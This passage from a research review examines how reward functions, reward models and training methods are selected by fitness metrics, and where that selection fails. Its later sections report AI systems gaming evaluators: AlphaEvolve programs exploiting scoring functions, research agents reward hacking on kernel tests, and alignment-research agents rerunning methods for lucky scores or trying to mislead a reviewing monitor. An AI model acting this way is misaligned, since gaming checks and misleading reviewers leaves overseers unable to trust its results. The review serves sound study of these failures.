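The new evaluators preferred the policy from the human-judged search with both search methods and on all three tasks. The preference was moderate, since a lead of 70 points corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of votes. Small rating gaps are weak evidence, because one vote between equally rated policies moves them 32 points apart, which is more than the human driver's lead over REvolve. Each search also ran only twice, because a generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

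The searches judged by people also scored higher on the handwritten formulas, which is surprising because the other searches selected on those formulas directly. The most likely reason is that people gave GPT-4 advice as well as votes, whereas it received only training statistics in the formula-based searches. The experiment changed both the selection method and the feedback, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from better selection.

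One of the formulas was also faulty. Hazra and colleagues trained new driving policies on REvolve's best reward in an area with heavier traffic. These policies lasted an average of 135 steps before a collision or a speeding violation ended the episode, while a human driver completed all 1,000 steps of every drive. Yet the policies scored 0.68 on the formula, and the human scored only slightly higher, at 0.75. The formula mainly measures speed and distance from the planned path, so a car that drives neatly until it crashes can score well. Human judges could also overrate such a car if the clip ended before the crash.

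### A vision-language model as judge

Human votes take time, and the number needed grows with the number of policies. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a different team from Eureka's, gave most of the judging to a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. Their agents race in the video game *Gran Turismo 7*, and the goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each of four rounds has five steps:

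1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the judge's earlier verdicts.
3. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each, for a fifth of the full training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from wins and losses, turns the verdicts into a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and writes comments for the next round.

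The judge receives video and telemetry from the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. It describes the two agents' driving in each 15-second clip, and a language model then reads all the descriptions and picks a winner. A full race has four laps and takes 10 to 30 minutes, so the judge does not evaluate most of it.

The filter uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, a version of which had helped practitioners choose rewards in the studies by Muslimani and colleagues. For each earlier verdict, the filter calculates the average reward per step that a candidate would have given to each of the two recorded drives. If the candidate favours the judge's preferred drive in P of n verdicts, its coefficient is

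(2P − n)/n.

A reward that agrees with 24 of 30 verdicts scores 0.6.

The filter probably made little difference in these experiments. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested how well the coefficient predicts which of two rewards will train the preferred agent, and it did clearly better than guessing only when calculated from about 100 verdicts. A run collects ten verdicts per round, so even the last filter has only 30. The test may also overstate the coefficient's accuracy, because the verdicts used to calculate it were among those it had to predict.

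Rewards that agree closely on recorded drives can still lead to different behaviour after training. The team adjusted the weights of two poor rewards until their values correlated almost perfectly with those of a good one. In one case, the retrained agent finished in better positions but collided more often.

To evaluate the final agents, the team compared them with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward experts had refined over a long period. Any agent that spent more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents failed the test:

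| Version, ten runs each | Passed | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Full system with model-written comments | 3 | 1 |

The last version still used the model judge to rank the agents and lacked only the human comments. Model rankings alone didn't keep the agents within the limits, but adding one person's comments on one agent per round mostly did. The difference between ten passes and three is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between ten and eight could easily be. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, so another user might get different results.

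The team also measured the judge's errors. Ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents from ten rounds and chose the better one:

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Another person, using video | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1, using video and telemetry | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1, using telemetry only | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1, using video only | 63.0 |

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of accuracy if every pair has a correct answer and judges make mistakes independently. Under those assumptions, two people who are each right 88 per cent of the time would agree on about 78.5 per cent of pairs. GPT-4.1 would have to be right about 82 per cent of the time with both inputs, and 67 per cent with video alone, to agree with people as often as it did. These estimates are too high if people and the model make the same mistakes, which can't be detected from agreement rates.

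GPT-4.1 therefore relied mainly on telemetry, which covers only the quantities someone chose to record. Newer models would probably judge video better, but if given video of only the first lap, they would still miss what happened in the last three.

Some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. Every reward the team trained on penalised leaving the track, but only 3.5 per cent penalised overtaking while off it, so gaining a place may sometimes have been worth the penalty for leaving the track. After seeing the shortcuts, the researchers added time off the course to their evaluation. The evaluation keeps only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, so an agent that drove dangerously in a few races could still pass.

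The system also worked for goals with no established metric. For each of two such goals, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, a single run produced an agent that satisfied human viewers.

### A language model that writes the metric

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, in which a language model writes both the rewards and the fitness metric. A user describes the robot's sensors, actions and goal in words. The model writes eight rewards, and the system trains a policy on each and records the robot's movements. The model then proposes a fitness metric and writes one program to calculate it and another to rank the policies. It does this three times, producing three "analyzers" that choose the best reward by majority vote. The system keeps the same analyzers for the rest of the five-round search.

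The experiments ran each method ten times on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The table gives averages from training on four new random seeds:

| Task and measure | Benchmark's reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt given a metric | Best of ten LEARN-Opt searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
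| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Pole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |

The best of ten LEARN-Opt searches beat the benchmark's reward on four tasks, but the average search did worse than that reward on every task. The researchers identified the best search using metrics they had written themselves, which LEARN-Opt is meant to make unnecessary. A user without such a metric would have ten rewards, one from each search, and no clear way to choose among them.

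To measure the analyzers' errors, the researchers took 150 sets of trained policies and checked whether the analyzers' vote picked the same winner as the researchers' own metrics. Accuracy improved as the number of analyzers rose to three, with no significant gain beyond that, and fell when each analyzer used more metrics. When the search used the researchers' metric for the ant, which is its average forward speed, the average result rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The model-written metrics had apparently caused some searches to produce much worse results. Using the researchers' metric made little difference for the humanoid and the cabinet, and the pole's average error was higher with it.

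The selected rewards also produced better policies on the random seed used in the search than on new seeds. The average LEARN-Opt policy kept the drawer open for 36 per cent of steps on the search seed, compared with 15 per cent on new seeds.

LEARN-Opt is a weaker test than the other systems of whether a reward captures the intended behavior, because it uses only numerical metrics. Rewards are selected using the model's metrics and then evaluated using the researchers'. An ant that reached a speed of 8 by lurching would count as a success at both stages.

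### Whether a metric is easier to write than a reward

Selecting rewards by performance makes most sense if F is easier to get right than R. Ma and colleagues, writing about Eureka, say that people can easily define F for a wide range of robot tasks, though not for tasks such as a stable gait. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues reply that designing a metric is "not necessarily simpler than directly designing the reward function itself". Hazra and colleagues call the problem a chicken-and-egg dilemma, since anyone who can design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward just as easily.

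Hazra and colleagues' own door-opening task is a counterexample. Their metric gives a higher score for opening the door in fewer steps and zero for failing to open it. The expert's reward combines the palm's distance from the handle, the angle of the hinge, a penalty for fast joint movements and bonuses at three stages of opening. A designer can write the metric without knowing anything about how a robot hand learns. The new evaluators also judged the results of the formula-guided searches better than those of the experts' rewards on all three tasks, so even imperfect metrics were useful for selection.

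Their driving task supports the other side, because the metric was no simpler than the expert's reward and still gave a high score to cars that crashed early. The metric includes a target range for speed, outer limits, a tolerance for straying from the path and a penalty for collisions. It has ten constants, some of which follow from others. The reward also has ten, counting its four weights.

Sportsmanship was even harder to define. The Gran Turismo team set its limits on contact and leaving the track by measuring the behavior of the agent GT Sophy, so its metric depended on experts having already solved the problem by hand. Without such an agent, someone would have had to decide how much contact is acceptable.

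The evidence therefore favours the Eureka team's position when sensors can measure success, and the Gran Turismo team's position when the designer also cares about how the agent behaves along the way. A judge helps most in the second case, because people can often recognize good driving that they can't define. This ability has limits, since people who knew the game disagreed about more than a fifth of the pairs.

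### How far judges reduce the risk

Judges reduce specification risk when they can see a fault and know to object to it. Viewers would probably reject the lurching humanoid at a glance, but would be less likely to notice slow damage to a steady runner's joints. Video from a simulator without people can't show how the runner would behave near people.

The remaining risk comes from the choice of footage, the question the judge is asked and the judge's own taste. New evaluators, like those who tested REvolve, can reveal that a policy only suited the first group's tastes, but they can't reveal a fault that none of the clips show. A model judge also has to infer from a written goal what the designer wants, and in the Gran Turismo experiment it did so poorly without a person's comments.

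Human judges, unlike a fixed metric, can object to something nobody anticipated. The ant's user had no rule about which way up it should lie until it lay the wrong way up. A designer can use such objections to improve F, and rely on the formula to measure what people judge badly, such as small differences in speed. The Gran Turismo researchers did this with their limit on time off the course, which a computer could apply to far more racing than people could reasonably watch.

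## Reward models and training methods for language models chosen by their results

The racing-game team had a judge compare agents after training, but developers of language models more often use human judgement during training. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a network called a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

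Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual method, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If the network gives scores r₁ and r₂ to two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. A learning algorithm such as PPO then changes the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here R is the reward model, A includes the language model that training starts from, and A(R) is the resulting language model.

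Developers mostly choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer in a labelled comparison above the other. Like the descriptive test of a reward, measuring accuracy doesn't require training a language model with the reward model. It is useful only if accurate reward models also produce good language models.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

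Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked this with nine reward models. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer each reward model ranked highest with one it ranked lower. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

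The nine trained models scored between 1,172 and 1,216, a gap at which the top model would win about 56 per cent of votes against the bottom one. The untrained Llama scored 1,178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring model.

Scores on RewardBench, then the standard accuracy test, correlated negatively with these results. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark. With nine models, the 95 per cent interval around that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures across many kinds of prompt, and the best of many noisy predictors tends to look better than it is. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because all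 nine reward models scored well on it and so differed little.

Malik and colleagues built a harder test, in which a reward model's task is usually to pick the one correct answer out of four. They compared accuracy on this test with performance in two uses of reward models, one of which was best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers without further training. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 answers per prompt, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

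The results were different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train the same language model on 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well if they came from the same model family as the language model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from another family, and these often failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading the leading one. Booth and colleagues had similarly found that the best reward in a gridworld depended on the learner.

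*R-Align* (2026) reports two training runs that started from the same language model but used different reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. One language model kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and following instructions, while the other collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the reward curves did not show which run was failing. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes the link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance as still poorly understood.

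In some studies, a reward model's accuracy does predict performance. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models that evaluate videos of simulated robots and the performance of robots trained with those models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a test built around individual users' preferences predicts the results of both best-of-n selection and PPO much better than other benchmarks do. Accuracy can therefore be useful, but how useful depends on the comparisons used to measure it and on what the developer does with the scores.

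### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

PPO and similar algorithms sample answers from the language model, then make an answer more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each possible answer. A small training step changes the number for answer y in proportion to

p(y) × (R(y) − average R),

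where p(y) is how often the model gives that answer. The size of the gap between rewards therefore matters, whereas accuracy depends only on their order.

Suppose a language model answers a question in four ways, and two reward models score the answers on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
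| Partly right | 40% | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 50% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.0 |
| Gibberish | almost never | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

Reward model X ranks all six pairs correctly. Y makes one mistake, scoring gibberish above a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.972 under X and 0.3 under Y. For the right answer, the training step is proportional to 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.0028 with X and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 with Y, which is 25 times as large. The steps for the partly right and wrong answers differ by the same factor, so at first the true quality of the model's answers rises 25 times as fast with Y, even though Y is less accurate.

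Almost all of X's range separates gibberish from everything else, but the language model rarely writes gibberish, which is also why Y's one mistake does no harm. In this example, a developer could compensate by making X's training steps 25 times as large, but in practice the same step size has to suit thousands of prompts with different gaps.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward of the language model's answers. In the example, the variance is 0.000176 for X and 0.11 for Y. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The result holds whether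 the reward is true quality or the reward model's own score. Because variance depends on which answers the language model tends to give, a reward model that works well for one language model can give nearly equal rewards to the answers of another.

They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model as the source of true quality. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of answers, some from the language model itself and some from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. These are four of the seven rewards they compared:

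| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66 | 63 |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59 | 76 |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the language model, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical, as Razin and colleagues note. For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models raised true quality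 faster than training on the true scores did. With longer training, its benefit levelled off earlier and could reverse, as the language model began to exploit the reward model's errors.

A limited training budget has much the same effect here as limited planning had on the simulated birds, which ate more worms when they also pursued novelty.

The mechanism also explains much of the conflicting evidence. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO likewise used each reward model only to choose and rank answers, which is probably why accuracy predicted their results fairly well. In *RoboReward*, accuracy meant a small average error in the predicted reward, and a reward model whose scores were all close together would do badly on that measure.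 Variance alone doesn't reliably predict results either. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not in true quality.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends the argument to individual errors. Errors affect training in different ways, and some may help, but accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful.

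### Benchmarks as the fitness metric

If no test that uses little compute reliably predicts how a reward model will perform in training, developers have a good reason to train on several and keep the one that gives the best language model. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but say it is too expensive for routine use. The method also requires a fitness metric F for language models, which in practice is a set of benchmarks or votes like those on Chatbot Arena.

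For language models, F and R are often the same kind of function, whereas for robots they usually look different, since F measures distance and R guides the joints. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics both give a text a score meant to match human judgement. On one test of translations from English into Chinese, a small metric from 2022 picked the better translation 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o, although it did much worse on translations from Chinese into English. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, and Gehrmann argues that they therefore repeat each other's mistakes.

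The similarity between R and F weakens selection by results. Gehrmann notes that developers commonly use metrics to produce the training data for reward models. If the same judge labels that data and later grades the trained language model, R and F will share its errors. For example, if the judge favours long answers, the reward model would too, and the judge would then give the resulting language model a high grade. A benchmark with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, avoids this fault but covers only part of what people want from a language model.

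Training directly on a metric has a poor record. Gehrmann describes early systems that used word overlap with a reference text as the reward and learned to produce text that scored well but wasn't fluent. An outer loop optimizes the metric less strongly than direct training does, but Goodhart effects can still appear when it tries enough candidates. Direct evidence about repeated selection on benchmark scores comes mostly from searches over programs, agents and training methods.

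### Programs that exploit the evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to evolve computer programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores each candidate program. The system can't edit this function. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Several of the mathematicians published new results.

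Candidates often exploited the evaluation function. One user's search produced a new kind of list with its own definition of length, which presumably misled a function that checked the list's length. Another user said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The designers had added an automatic critic that looked for known loopholes before each experiment. It caught common ones, but new ones kept appearing. Users typically ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the best constructions, repaired the evaluation function and started again.

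AlphaEvolve searches over programs and scores each one directly, so a program can contain a trick that fools the evaluator. A reward search instead scores policies trained on the candidate rewards. To fool its score, F, a trick has to appear in the behaviour of a policy that never trained on F. Otherwise the two methods work alike: both score many candidates and use a language model to revise the better ones. A reward search whose language model sees F after every round may therefore find the same loopholes, but more slowly.

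A strict F can also stall a search. One mathematician's evaluation function gave almost no credit for partial solutions, so the scores stopped guiding the search once it had found the easy solutions. The mathematician asked about giving partial credit, but worried that in this problem a 99 per cent complete solution looks very different from a complete one. A member of AlphaEvolve's team suggested a heavy penalty for missing parts, so that complete solutions would still rank first. Making F denser in this way carries the same risk of misdirection as making a reward denser.

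The evidence consists of interviews, messages and usage records. The researchers, who built the interface, don't report how often exploitation occurred. Their users were also unusually able to spot false results, because a mathematician can check whether a construction has the required property. Someone selecting a reward for a household robot would find false results harder to spot.

### Research agents with separate inner and outer scores

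A search can also keep the score that candidates work towards apart from the score that decides which of them survive. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this in a system called AIDE², which searches over research agents. Each agent is a program that directs a language model to improve code for a given task, such as training a classifier. The system works as follows:

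1. An inner-loop agent edits the code for each task within a fixed budget. It sees a public score after each attempt.
2. The agent submits one solution per task, and the system scores it on private data that the agent never sees. The average private score is the agent's grade.
3. An outer-loop agent reads the earlier agents' code and grades, and rewrites the best agent so far.
4. The system keeps the rewrite if its grade is higher.

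In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then compared the starting agent and two of the accepted agents, from steps 47 and 85, with an agent that their company's engineers had developed over two years. Apart from the first row, these results come from tests that played no part in selection:

| Test | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Engineers' agent |
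|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade used for selection | 0.703 | – | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Research codebases (improvement, %) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Reward hacking on kernel tasks (%) | 55 | 39 | 32 | 39 |

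The last row concerns kernels, short programs that perform a single operation on a graphics processor. The agents tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put each kernel into the training program of a complete neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster in the isolated test but either crashed in the training program or kept less than half of that speedup there.

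The rate fell from 21 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training program to 12. If the cases were independent, chance could produce a fall this large about one time in 30, but the evidence is probably weaker than that because some cases involve similar kernels. The final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is only three cases. The definition also counts any speedup that fails to carry over as a hack, whether or not the agent exploited the test. A kernel with no speedup can't count as a hack, so an agent that found fewer fast kernels would also have a lower rate.

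Selecting on private scores changed which rewrites survived. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a search that selected on public scores would have preferred them. This makes it plausible that separating the two scores favoured agents whose solutions hold up outside the test they can see. Showing that the separation caused the fall in hacking would require a second search that selected on public scores, with everything else unchanged.

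Another possible explanation is the final agent's instructions, which state that private data will decide the score and that the language model should prefer robust solutions. These instructions alone could reduce hacking. The agent also contains a patch for a scoring script that used to fail on every test case whenever one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a fault that the search might have exploited instead. Even so, a candidate changed how a task scored it, and a designer would want to review any such change by hand.

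The inner-loop agents never see the private data, but the outer-loop agent reads the private grades before writing each new candidate, so it can fit its rewrites to them, much as Eureka's language model could fit its rewards to F. The held-out tests are therefore better evidence of progress than the rise in the grade, which is also measured at the highest of about 100 noisy results.

AIDE² selects agents rather than rewards, and its inner loop searches for code without training a policy. Reward search already has a similar separation between training and selection, since the policy trains on the reward R and the loop selects rewards using the metric F. The study suggests going further by computing F in situations that neither the policy nor the language model writing the rewards has encountered. For a humanoid runner, these could include new terrain, but a distance metric would still give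 credit for lurching across it.

### Automated researchers that search for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied an outer loop to a problem closer to reward design, choosing among complete training methods that each have their own objective and data. The aim is to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

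For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before)/(1 − score before).

F is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method can't make up for failing one benchmark by excelling at the others. For example, a method that achieves 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on three benchmarks has an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

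Chen and colleagues took several precautions against gaming. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A monitor read each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. One more benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden throughout. Finally, they tested the chosen methods on models up to 4.7 times as large and with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

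The top-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and results on the Petri audits also improved in almost every case. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the gains didn't carry over. This is some of the clearest evidence that the breadth of F affects whether selected candidates do what the designer wants.

A second monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour. The count is a minimum, because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the methods and confirmed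 the cheating, and may have failed to recognize some of it.

Methods with equal benchmark scores could still lead to different behaviour. In an additional test, the researchers made agents propose more unusual methods, which did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In the Petri audits, however, the unusual method was much better at preventing attempts to gain power but worse at preventing sycophancy.

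The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison resembles the one between Eureka and the experts, since the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and treat the result as a sign that agents can suggest promising methods for people to refine.

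In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The search used Petri scores to pick the best version, so the 65 per cent is not an independent test result, unlike the small models' audit scores.

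*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong when no such test exists. Much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check. Automated work on those problems could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving developers confident in a system that is not safe. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. They accept that the benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that the agents have nothing to optimize when nobody has yet measured a failure.
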